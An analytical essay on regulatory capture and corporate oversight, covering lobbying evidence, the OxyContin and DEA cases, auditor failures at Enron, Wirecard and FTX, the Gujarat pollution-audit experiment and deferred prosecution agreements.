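Lobbying can be a means of capture, but most lobbying is lawful and some of it improves policy. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines it as the private transfer of information from interest groups to politicians and their staff. A factory owner who tells a legislator that a proposed filter doesn't fit his chimneys is lobbying, and he may be right. Underfunding and honest error can weaken regulation without capture. An agency with ten inspectors for a thousand factories will miss violations even if nobody tries to influence it. But if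 the factories lobbied to keep the number of inspectors at ten, the shortage could be evidence of capture.

### How an industry can steer a regulator

The most basic mechanism is that weakening a rule can bring large gains to a few companies while spreading the losses across the public. Suppose weakening a rule would give five companies $20 million each and cost 100 million people $2 each. The public would lose twice what the companies gain, but no individual would have a reason to spend even an afternoon opposing the change. Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Consistent with the argument, de Figueiredo and Richter report that corporations and trade associations account for over 84% of what interest groups spend on lobbying the federal government, while membership groups devoted to an issue or ideology account for 2%.

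Regulators also depend on companies for data. GM, for example, paid for the federal experiments on leaded gasoline, and Ethyl could approve the drafts. An official may reach a reasonable conclusion from such evidence and still serve the industry, because the industry chose what evidence the official sees. Under the strict test, though, this dependence is capture only if the company deliberately used it to divert policy.

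Companies could reward lenient officials with jobs later. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior post at Comcast, which the commission regulated, after casting pivotal votes for a series of industry-friendly decisions. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in cases like this, but they compare the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him. An official who hopes for an industry job might even regulate strictly, to show companies that his expertise is worth paying for.

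There is better evidence that connections are worth money to lobbyists. De Figueiredo and Richter describe research finding that former Senate staff who became lobbyists lost 23% of their revenue after the senator they had worked for left office. Their knowledge of policy had presumably not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

Campaign contributions can influence a regulator through Congress. Congress sets the budget of the SEC, the stock market regulator, and the Senate confirms its commissioners, so pursuing a company with allies in Congress may be risky for the agency. Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters?* (2012) describes a study by Fulmer and Knill, who found that executives received lighter penalties if their companies' political committees had made campaign contributions. Those companies may also have had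 better lawyers or faced weaker cases, so the contributions may not have caused the lighter penalties.

Fees may also influence regulators. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA towards the cost of reviewing their products. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, so the fee does not buy approval, and it protects the agency from underfunding. But Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry before each renewal. Fees have more influence where companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, so it lost income whenever one switched to another agency. Carpenter and Moss note that banks have chosen their legal form to get the least rigorous regulator, and that this office exempted its banks from state mortgage laws.

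Companies can also threaten an official with lawsuits or political trouble, or persuade him over years of contact to see problems as they do. Carpenter and Moss call this persuasion cultural capture, but only if the companies intend it. The term doesn't cover an official who comes to share an industry's views on his own, even if he regulates badly as a result.

### Lobbying and the detection of fraud

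If lobbying weakens enforcement, fraud should last longer at companies that lobby. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008), a draft of a study published in 2011, tested this on 205 large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. It matched the frauds, taken from a list compiled by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, with the lobbying reports that companies must file with the Senate.

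Frauds lasted 711 days on average at companies that lobbied and 594 days at companies that didn't. The 117-day difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), but it grew to about 300 days when Yu and Yu adjusted for the company's size, industry and market value relative to its book value. Companies also spent 29% more on lobbying in the years when they were committing fraud than in other years. Because this compares each company with itself, permanent differences between companies can't explain the increase.

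Regulators uncovered 12% of the frauds at companies that lobbied and 19% of those at other companies, so the study reported that lobbying companies were 38% less likely to be caught by regulators. The averages imply that about 68 of the 205 frauds were at companies that lobbied. Regulators uncovered roughly eight of those and would have uncovered 13 at the higher rate, so the 38% reflects a difference of about five cases. The Sunlight Foundation reported the figure as a 38% lower chance of detection by anyone, which the study could not have measured because every fraud in it had been detected.

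The main limitation of Yu and Yu's study is that it covers only companies whose fraud was detected. If lobbying helps others escape altogether, the delay in detection that the study found understates the effect of lobbying. But companies that lobby may also have more complicated businesses, where fraud is harder to find regardless of politics. Yu and Yu's results did not change when they added measures of complexity, such as the number of business segments. The study still doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. Enron did lobby to keep certain debts off its books and to prevent regulation of its derivatives trading, which is much closer to the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss want.

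At the 8% return used earlier to discount late penalties, a 300-day delay reduces the cost of an eventual penalty by only about 6%. Managers may gain more from the delay than the company does, because they can sell their shares before the price falls. Yu and Yu found that insiders at companies that lobbied sold about four times as much stock during the fraud as insiders at companies that did not.

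*Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) looked at an earlier stage of oversight and found the opposite pattern. The SEC reviews companies' annual reports and sends comment letters when it has questions. Between 2005 and 2012, companies that made political contributions had a 38.5% chance of receiving a letter in a given year, compared with 33.7% for similar companies that made none. The reviews of politically connected companies also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Companies that had lobbied the SEC directly were also more likely to get letters.

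Heese and colleagues think the SEC may treat political connections as a warning sign. If its comment letters resolve problems early, that could help explain why earlier studies found fewer enforcement actions against connected companies. This explanation is reasonable, but a letter harms a company far less than a prosecution. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners, who vote on enforcement but have no direct part in comment letters, so politics could influence enforcement without influencing the letters. The letters are good evidence against capture of the whole agency, but much weaker evidence against favouritism in enforcement.

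### What lobbying returns

Researchers can seldom calculate the return on lobbying, because the benefits of a law are usually indirect and spread over many years. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 was an exception. It let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, and they had to disclose how much they brought back. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) estimated that companies lobbying for the provision saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent. The drug company Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying for it and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

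The ratio counts the entire saving as a return on lobbying. In *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) instead estimated how much tax each extra dollar of lobbying saved. To isolate differences in lobbying that did not simply reflect a company's foreign profit, they used the politics of the member of Congress to whom each company had historically given most, on the theory that a company with a conservative ally needs less lobbying to win a tax cut. They found that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings for the median company. The method fails if companies with conservative allies also differ in how much foreign profit they hold for other reasons.

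Even the $32 figure may be misleading, because the tax break was open to companies that had not lobbied. Eli Lilly would have saved just as much if its rivals had secured the law without its help. Its own $8.52 million bought a higher chance that the law would pass. If the spending raised that chance by one percentage point, it was worth $20 million, or about $2.35 for each dollar. That would still be an excellent return, but nobody knows how much the spending raised the chance.

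Lobbying for the tax holiday was also unusually successful. Congress was about to gain some $50 billion by ending an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, and companies competed over how to use the money. Stephen Mazza, who co-wrote the study, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knew whether such returns were normal. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* avoids some of the bias of studying a successful campaign by including universities whose lobbying failed. Universities seeking federal grants earned roughly nothing from lobbying unless a legislator from their state or district sat on an appropriations committee. They received $11 to $17 per dollar spent on lobbying if that legislator was a senator, and $20 to $36 if it was a House member.

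The tax holiday did poorly at its stated purpose of promoting investment and jobs in the United States. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that companies paid shareholders 60 to 92 cents of each repatriated dollar. Another study they cite found that companies with easy access to capital changed their payouts little and did not increase domestic investment.

### OxyContin and the strict test

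In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a painkiller from Purdue Pharma that releases the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. The label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No clinical study of OxyContin had shown this, and users could bypass the slow release by crushing the tablet. The label warned that crushing could release a toxic dose. In 2001, after widespread abuse, the FDA removed the sentence about abuse liability and added its strongest type of warning.

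The public interest is fairly easy to define here, because federal law forbids misleading drug labels. The label's sentence about abuse departed from that standard and helped Purdue, which later pleaded guilty to crimes over its marketing of the drug. The third requirement is harder to establish, because the FDA could have made an honest error. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office, which investigated in 2003, that they had believed a slow-release drug would be less attractive to abusers. But according to press accounts of a 2006 Justice Department memo, Purdue staff helped the FDA's medical examiner, Curtis Wright, write parts of his review. If so, the company acted to influence the decision in a way that went well beyond submitting data. Accounts differ, though, on who drafted the sentence about abuse.

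Wright left the FDA and was working for Purdue within about three years of the approval. People cite this fact most often, but it is the weakest evidence on its own. It would establish intent if Purdue had offered or hinted at the job while he was reviewing the drug, but no published document shows that it did. The approval was also a single decision, whereas the definition requires a repeated pattern. The approval therefore meets the first two requirements better than the third.

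The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) licenses the companies that distribute opioids to pharmacies, and could freeze a distributor's shipments at once if it found an "imminent danger" to the public. In 2016 Congress redefined this as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious harm or abuse. An immediate threat is difficult to show against a distributor, because its pills pass through a pharmacy before anyone takes them. The law also let companies submit a plan for correcting violations before they lost their licences.

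The evidence of industry action is strong. The Washington Post and *60 Minutes* reported in 2017 that the drug industry had spent $102 million lobbying Congress on this bill and others between 2014 and 2016. They also reported that a former DEA lawyer who had gone to work for the industry helped write an early version of the bill. The campaign aimed to narrow the DEA's enforcement power, so there is little doubt about intent either.

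The public interest is harder to establish, because Congress passed the bill without a recorded objection and the president signed it. Policy moved in the industry's favour compared with the earlier statute, but the DEA was following the law as amended. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, but they consider deregulation by elected representatives less likely to meet it. The bill's supporters said it clarified a vague standard and protected patients' supply of medicine, and the DEA's leaders had accepted the final wording. A critic would have to show that the suspensions the law prevented would have done more good than harm.

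The 2016 law cannot explain the earlier drop in enforcement. According to the Post, the DEA issued 65 immediate suspensions in the 2011 fiscal year and nine in 2014, two years before the law passed. Industry pressure inside the Justice Department may have contributed, but a change of legal strategy could have had the same effect. The law is still a strong candidate for corrosive capture because the industry's actions are so well documented, but proving it would require measuring the harm.

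### Unproven capture and the available safeguards

Carpenter and Moss believe that people allege capture far too readily. Their oldest example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new railroad regulator, because the regulator would come to take the railroads' view. The letter shows only that an interested observer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture happened. They find the evidence of industry intent incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected established airlines from competition and is probably the best American example of capture.

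They accept that their test will miss some real capture. Companies seldom write down an intention to mislead a regulator, and outsiders rarely see the document when they do. Philip Morris's plan to put "sand in the gears" of the EPA is known only because tobacco companies' internal documents became public. Failure to meet the test should therefore count as a lack of proof, not as evidence that the regulator was independent.

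Disclosure makes research on lobbying possible, and some evidence suggests that tighter rules reduce the value of lobbying to companies. In September 2007 Congress strengthened lobbying disclosure and restricted gifts to legislators. *How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* (2020) found that the shares of companies that spent more on lobbying fell further around the law's passage than those of comparison companies. Investors apparently expected the law to cost these companies something, but share prices cannot show whether it did or whether regulation improved.

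American lobbying disclosure rules still leave large gaps. De Figueiredo and Richter point out that lobbyists need not name the legislators they approach, and that companies generally need not report the dues they pay to trade associations that lobby for them. A company can therefore influence a rule without appearing in the disclosure data.

Another approach is to give officials less discretion to spare a favoured company. Since 2002 the SEC has had to review every listed company at least once every three years, and it publishes its comment letters and the replies. Heese and colleagues found that connected companies received more letters, which suggests that this part of the agency resists pressure. They did not compare this with the period before the requirement, however, so the rule may not be the reason.

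*Preventing Regulatory Capture* also examines consumer advocates, courts and White House review as possible checks. Advocates most directly address losses spread across many consumers, because they can be paid to do work that no individual consumer would take on. The book's case studies, which range from the FDA to the Department of Transportation, found that capture was far from complete and credited various existing limits on industry influence. Case studies are poorly suited to measuring how much each limit contributes, which would require comparing similar agencies with and without it, or the same agency before and after the limit was introduced.

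## Auditors as outside checkers paid by the company

Agencies rarely have enough staff to check companies' records, so the law often makes companies hire an outsider to do it. A gatekeeper is an outside professional whose approval a company needs and usually pays for. The most familiar is the auditor, who examines a company's accounts before investors and lenders rely on them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, observe that auditors in many industries have the same conflict of interest, because the company they examine chooses them, pays them and receives their report.

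### What an audit certifies

A company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor tests a sample of the entries, asks for supporting evidence, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty.

The opinion covers only errors large enough to matter to investors. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at about 5% of profit, so an auditor could miss a $10 million theft at a company with $1 billion in profit without doing anything wrong. A clean opinion also does not mean that the business is sound or its products are safe. A company can lose money every year and still get a clean opinion if it reports the losses.

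### The value of a reputation

The standard argument for trusting auditors is that their reputation is worth more to them than any one client. Suppose an audit firm has 2,000 clients, each bringing in $200,000 of profit a year, and would lose a tenth of them if it were caught approving false accounts. It would be risking $40 million a year to keep a client worth $200,000. Even a 1% chance of exposure would make the expected loss $400,000, twice the gain. On this view, companies can safely choose their own auditors, because an honest company wants an auditor whom investors believe.

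Consulting work weakens the argument. If the client also buys consulting, raising the firm's annual profit from that client to $10 million, approving false accounts is profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. Consulting also lets managers discreetly pressure the auditor. Investors may ask questions when a company dismisses its auditor, but few will notice if it buys less consulting.

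The partner in charge of the audit may also have a stronger incentive than the firm to keep the client. If 500 partners share the firm's profits equally, losing $40 million costs each of them $80,000. A partner who works mainly for one large client could lose far more than that if the client left. Unless he expects to be punished personally, he may prefer to keep the client even when the firm would be better off without it.

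A reputation for leniency can also win auditors business. Duflo and colleagues argue that it did so with polluting factories in India, which needed a report for the regulator and had no investors to convince. Companies that sell shares to the public have more reason to want a strict auditor, but a company with something to hide may still look for a lenient one.

Even an auditor who wants to find the truth gets much of the evidence from the company being audited. The collapses of Enron, Wirecard and FTX show how important it is for auditors to also seek evidence from other sources.

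### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron used separate entities called Raptors to keep some of its activities off its balance sheet. Arthur Andersen's audit team let Enron combine the Raptors' results so that they showed a positive return. For example, if one entity had a shortfall of $300 million and another a surplus of $400 million, combining them would show a surplus of $100 million and hide a reportable shortfall. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), reproduced by Justia, Andersen's own experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules. Examining each entity separately would have exposed the problem, and the firm clearly had people who knew that.

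Andersen also sold Enron consulting and internal audit services, so it had more than the audit fee at stake and was partly checking its own work. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a senior accountant at Enron, warned its chief executive that the company could "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", and she also warned two Andersen partners. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported possible improprieties and the SEC opened an informal investigation. In November Enron announced it would restate its accounts, and it was bankrupt within a month.

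Prosecutors charged Andersen over its destruction of documents, not over its audits. On 9 October one of its lawyers noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day a partner told 89 employees at a training meeting that if they destroyed a document under the firm's normal policy and someone sued the day after, "that's great". Shredding continued until 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena. In 2002 a jury at one point declared itself deadlocked, but convicted the firm after ten days of deliberation.

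The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction in May 2005. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful", and without finding that the firm had any particular proceeding in mind when it encouraged the shredding. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without declaring Andersen innocent, but by then the firm had lost its clients and stopped auditing. That outcome influenced how prosecutors treated other companies.

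Andersen's collapse after Enron shows that an auditor's reputation can be worth a great deal, but the firm's earlier record suggests that clients are slow to react to audit failures. In June 2001 Andersen paid what the Supreme Court called a "massive fine" over its audits of Waste Management, and in July the SEC named one of its partners in a complaint about another client, Sunbeam. Andersen was still a leading auditor of large companies that autumn, though some clients may not have had time to leave.

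### Wirecard and EY

On 18 June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia. It collapsed a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that all the financial records for these accounts were forged, and that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion. Prosecutors say Wirecard had invented billions in revenue from partner companies that supposedly processed card payments for it.

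EY, one of the world's four largest audit firms, had given Wirecard clean opinions for about a decade. The decisive check was simply to ask the banks directly whether the money was there. A document from the company or its trustee can't prove this, because whoever invented the money can also forge the document. Reporters at the Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years. In April 2020 KPMG, a competitor of EY, reported after a special audit that it could not verify much of the partner business. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts in June, after two Philippine banks said the documents weren't theirs.

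In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and others of public importance. The fine was about 1/48,000 of the shareholders' reported losses, and by itself would hardly deter a firm of EY's size. The ban probably cost EY more, and it may also have to pay damages to investors.

The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. By July 2026 the court had sat for more than 270 days, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). Prosecutors had put the damage at just over €3 billion, but Kurier reports that the judges are using a figure of at least €747 million for sentencing. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported in December that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

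Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, denies the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that Jan Marsalek, a former executive who is now a fugitive, diverted the proceeds. In September 2026 the presiding judge said that the court had found no sign that the business existed, and warned Braun that the court could confiscate almost €39 million from him if it convicted him (finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026)). This dispute matters little for judging the audit, because the money was not in the accounts whether someone invented it or stole it, and the banks could have said so.

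### FTX and Prager Metis

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, and the relationship between the two companies was central to the misappropriation of billions of dollars of customers' assets. Auditors are supposed to pay special attention to dealings between companies under common control, so an obvious check would have been to trace what Alameda could take from FTX.

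Prager Metis, one of FTX's two auditors, issued two audit reports between February 2021 and April 2022. The SEC (2024) alleged that the firm had not adequately assessed whether it had the competence and resources for the job, and did not understand the risk Alameda posed. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) adds that nobody appeared to have reviewed some of the working papers. The fraud came to light after the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

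Prager Metis paid a $745,000 penalty over FTX and accepted restrictions on new clients, without admitting or denying the allegations. In April 2026 the partner who had led the audits agreed to a two-year suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over ‘Negligent’ Work* (2026). Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

The firm paid another $1.2 million to settle separate charges that it had not been independent of its clients. The SEC said the firm's contracts for more than 200 audits and other reviews contained indemnification provisions, which shift the cost of legal claims from the auditor to the client. An auditor protected in this way has less to lose from a careless audit.

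Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis settles SEC charges for faulty FTX audits* describes Prager Metis as relatively obscure before the scandal. A little-known firm has less reputation to lose, so the case for trusting it was weak. But the SEC's main allegation was that the auditors did not understand the client, and changing who paid them would not by itself have fixed that.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

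American auditors largely policed themselves until 2002, when Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors, under SEC supervision. It also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to their audit clients, required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor.

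These changes addressed consulting fees and made partners less dependent on one client. But the company still pays the auditor, and the directors who choose it still work for the company. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had supported this. The large number of restatements after new auditors took over Andersen's clients suggests that a new firm can find more errors, but those auditors worked under exceptional scrutiny.

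The PCAOB oversees audits of brokers and of companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. Wirecard was listed in Frankfurt and FTX was privately owned, so it would be unfair to blame the act for either failure. But both cases show that a company can attract investors or customers around the world without coming under the board's supervision.

The act's effect on audit quality is harder to judge. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so these figures do not describe audits in general, and there are no comparable inspections from before 2002. Restatement counts are also ambiguous, because a rise could mean worse accounts or better auditors. The board has no agreed measure of audit quality, and Mondaq's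 *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that one member was still asking whether the board should adopt a formal definition.

### The board's position in 2026

The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12% below its 2025 level, but the budget still needs the SEC's consent. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues that the levy that funds the board is in effect a tax on public companies and that fiscal discipline is compatible with effective regulation. Regulation could remain effective if the board had been wasting money, but fewer inspections would make poor audits harder to find.

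The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY (Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026)). His career is not evidence of capture on the strict test, and an overseer of auditors needs to understand auditing. The board's actions under him are more relevant. It has delayed a new standard for audit firms' internal quality control, and he has told staff to seek comments on which of the standard's requirements are unnecessary. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026)).

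The SEC may also take over much of the enforcement against auditors. In March it advertised jobs in a new group that will investigate violations of auditing standards, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the group could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. A good argument for this is that the law requires the PCAOB to keep its cases confidential until they end, which gives audit firms an incentive to drag them out. The SEC's chief accountant says that they do. But the SEC's own enforcement is shrinking, from 456 actions in the 2025 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

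The board is still pursuing enforcement. In November it created five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Its plan for 2026 to 2030 directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This is a sensible way to ration a smaller budget, but it gives up some prevention, because an auditor who never checks clients' cash balances with the bank does no visible damage until a client is found to have faked its balance.

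### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

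The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
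2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

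Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen, to compare what the auditors reported with the pollution the plants were releasing. The figures below are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of pollution readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
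| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Just within the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Just within the limit, according to back-checks | 9.7% | 9.4% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The reform cut this by 81%, to about five points. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, presumably because a reading far below it would have looked suspicious.

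A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and more accurate reports had made those plants more likely to be penalised.

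The plants were still far from clean. One measure of organic pollution in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre in back-checks, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring the average down to about 148, nearly five times the limit.

### Who should choose and pay the checker

The Gujarat results suggest that the company under examination should neither choose nor pay its auditor. Among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, those same firms were 18 percentage points less likely under the reformed system to report that a reading was within the limit. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A change in incentives was enough to remove most of the bias, which also counts against the view that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Duflo and colleagues attribute that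 view to earlier psychological research.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because nearly all the parts were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the money and still take bribes. If they were randomly assigned but paid too little, they could not afford to do the work. This reasoning is plausible, and a government that adopted only one part could not count on the same result.

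Applying the reform to financial audits would be harder, because two competent accountants can disagree about the value of a complicated contract, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later. Back-checks would work best on facts that someone outside the company can confirm. A second auditor who asked Wirecard's banks about its balances would have had a good chance of exposing the fraud. At Enron, an assigned auditor on a fixed fee would have had no consulting work to protect. FTX needed an auditor who understood its business, so a random draw would have to include only firms qualified to audit the client. That condition would also matter for audits of AI companies.

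Someone also has to run the pool. A regulator captured by the industry could favour lenient firms if it picked each auditor, whereas a random draw leaves less room for favouritism. Raising the money should be easier, because American public companies and brokers already pay into a common fund for the PCAOB, which was due to collect $306 million from them in 2026. Congress could collect audit fees the same way, though the sums would be much larger and the audit firms would probably lobby against it.

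## Deferred prosecution and repeat offending

Arthur Andersen's collapse made American prosecutors wary of convicting large companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* argues that defence lawyers changed policy by repeating the story of the firm's innocent employees. Prosecutors have since settled many cases against large companies with deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), in which they file charges and later drop them if the company meets set terms. Critics say these agreements let rich companies pay to avoid conviction and then offend again.

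### How an agreement works

A DPA usually follows these steps:

1. The company investigates itself, gives prosecutors what it finds and negotiates terms.
2. Prosecutors file a criminal charge in court along with the agreement. The company admits a written statement of facts and gives up its right to a speedy trial.
3. A judge approves the delay, but has little power over the terms. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Texas, notes that trial judges cannot review the substance of a DPA.
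4. For a fixed term, often three years, the company pays penalties, cooperates with investigators and improves its compliance programme, the internal system for preventing and detecting offences.
5. Prosecutors then ask the court to dismiss the charge. If they decide that the company has broken the agreement, they can prosecute it and use its own admissions as evidence.

In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors promise not to charge the company if it meets similar terms. They normally file nothing in court, so no judge is involved. A guilty plea leads to a conviction, and the judge sentences the company and can reject the plea deal. The mildest outcome is a declination, in which prosecutors decide not to prosecute, sometimes on condition that the company gives up its profits from the offence.

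Some agreements and pleas also require a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is keeping its promises. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a survey by a law firm that defends companies, describes the terms of three recent monitorships. The company proposed three candidates, and prosecutors could reject them all. The monitor had access to staff and records, and sent each report to the company and the prosecutors at the same time. The company had to adopt the monitor's recommendations unless it successfully contested them with the prosecutors. The company pays the monitor, as it pays its auditor, but it can't replace a strict monitor with a lenient one.

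### Whether conviction destroys companies

A conviction can hurt people who had no part in the offence, such as employees who lose their jobs and customers who lose a supplier. The danger is greatest where a company needs official approval to operate. A convicted audit firm can lose the right to audit listed companies, and a convicted contractor can lose government work. Deferred prosecution agreements can prevent this harm. They also help investigators, because a company that hopes to avoid conviction has a reason to hand over emails that prosecutors might otherwise never find.

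Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, followed publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 to test the fear that conviction causes a company to collapse. According to figures from his draft, reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of the 51 companies were still in business on the same stock exchange, without a merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged with other companies or been bought on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but not because of their convictions.

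A small but serious risk would be hard to see in a sample of this size. If each conviction carried a 1% chance of destroying the company, 51 convictions would produce no collapse about 60% of the time. Prosecutors may also have chosen to convict companies they expected to survive. Andersen would not have appeared in the sample, because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares.

Markoff accepts that some companies are vulnerable, and would keep DPAs for cases in which a conviction threatens the company's core business. He would seek convictions in most others. He also found that many plea agreements imposed compliance programmes, so prosecutors can get reforms without a DPA. His evidence suggests that prosecutors should have to explain why a particular company would fail if convicted, though it can't show that conviction is always safe.

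### Too big to jail

Brandon Garrett, a law professor whose database Markoff used, made the best-known case against these agreements in his 2014 book *Too Big to Jail*. He argued that the largest companies avoid conviction and that prosecutors seldom charge the people responsible. In about two-thirds of the agreements he studied, prosecutors charged no officers or employees. Shareholders, including many who bought their shares after the offence, then pay the fine.

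The figures on company size support part of this. According to *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, about 70% of the companies that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6% had 1,000 or more. The great majority of companies are small, so these shares can't show that small companies are likelier to face prosecution, as Public Citizen concludes. A better comparison is with the companies that received agreements. In one year's figures from the group, published by Common Dreams (2024), 10 of 14 such companies had at least 5,000 employees.

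Large companies are sometimes convicted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organization Size* shows that 19.4% of the organisations sentenced in fiscal year 2025 had 1,000 or more employees. Gibson Dunn reports that since 2022 every settlement with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more has included a guilty plea. Garrett's complaint therefore fits the years he studied better than it fits the biggest recent cases.

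Agreements also do not explain most of the long decline in prosecutions. Public Citizen counts 1,001 corporate prosecutions in President Clinton's second term and 647 in President Obama's, a fall of 354. Over the same period, agreements rose by 176, from 6 to 182. Even if every additional agreement had replaced a prosecution, that would account for only half of the fall. In fact, many of them came from a special programme for Swiss banks, which helped push the annual number of agreements to a peak of 73 in the 2015 fiscal year.

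### HSBC

In December 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering. Drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through its American business. The bank accepted a five-year deferred prosecution agreement that required a monitor, and it paid about $1.9 billion. That was roughly five weeks of its pre-tax profit for the year, which was about $20.6 billion. Prosecutors charged no HSBC executives over the failures.

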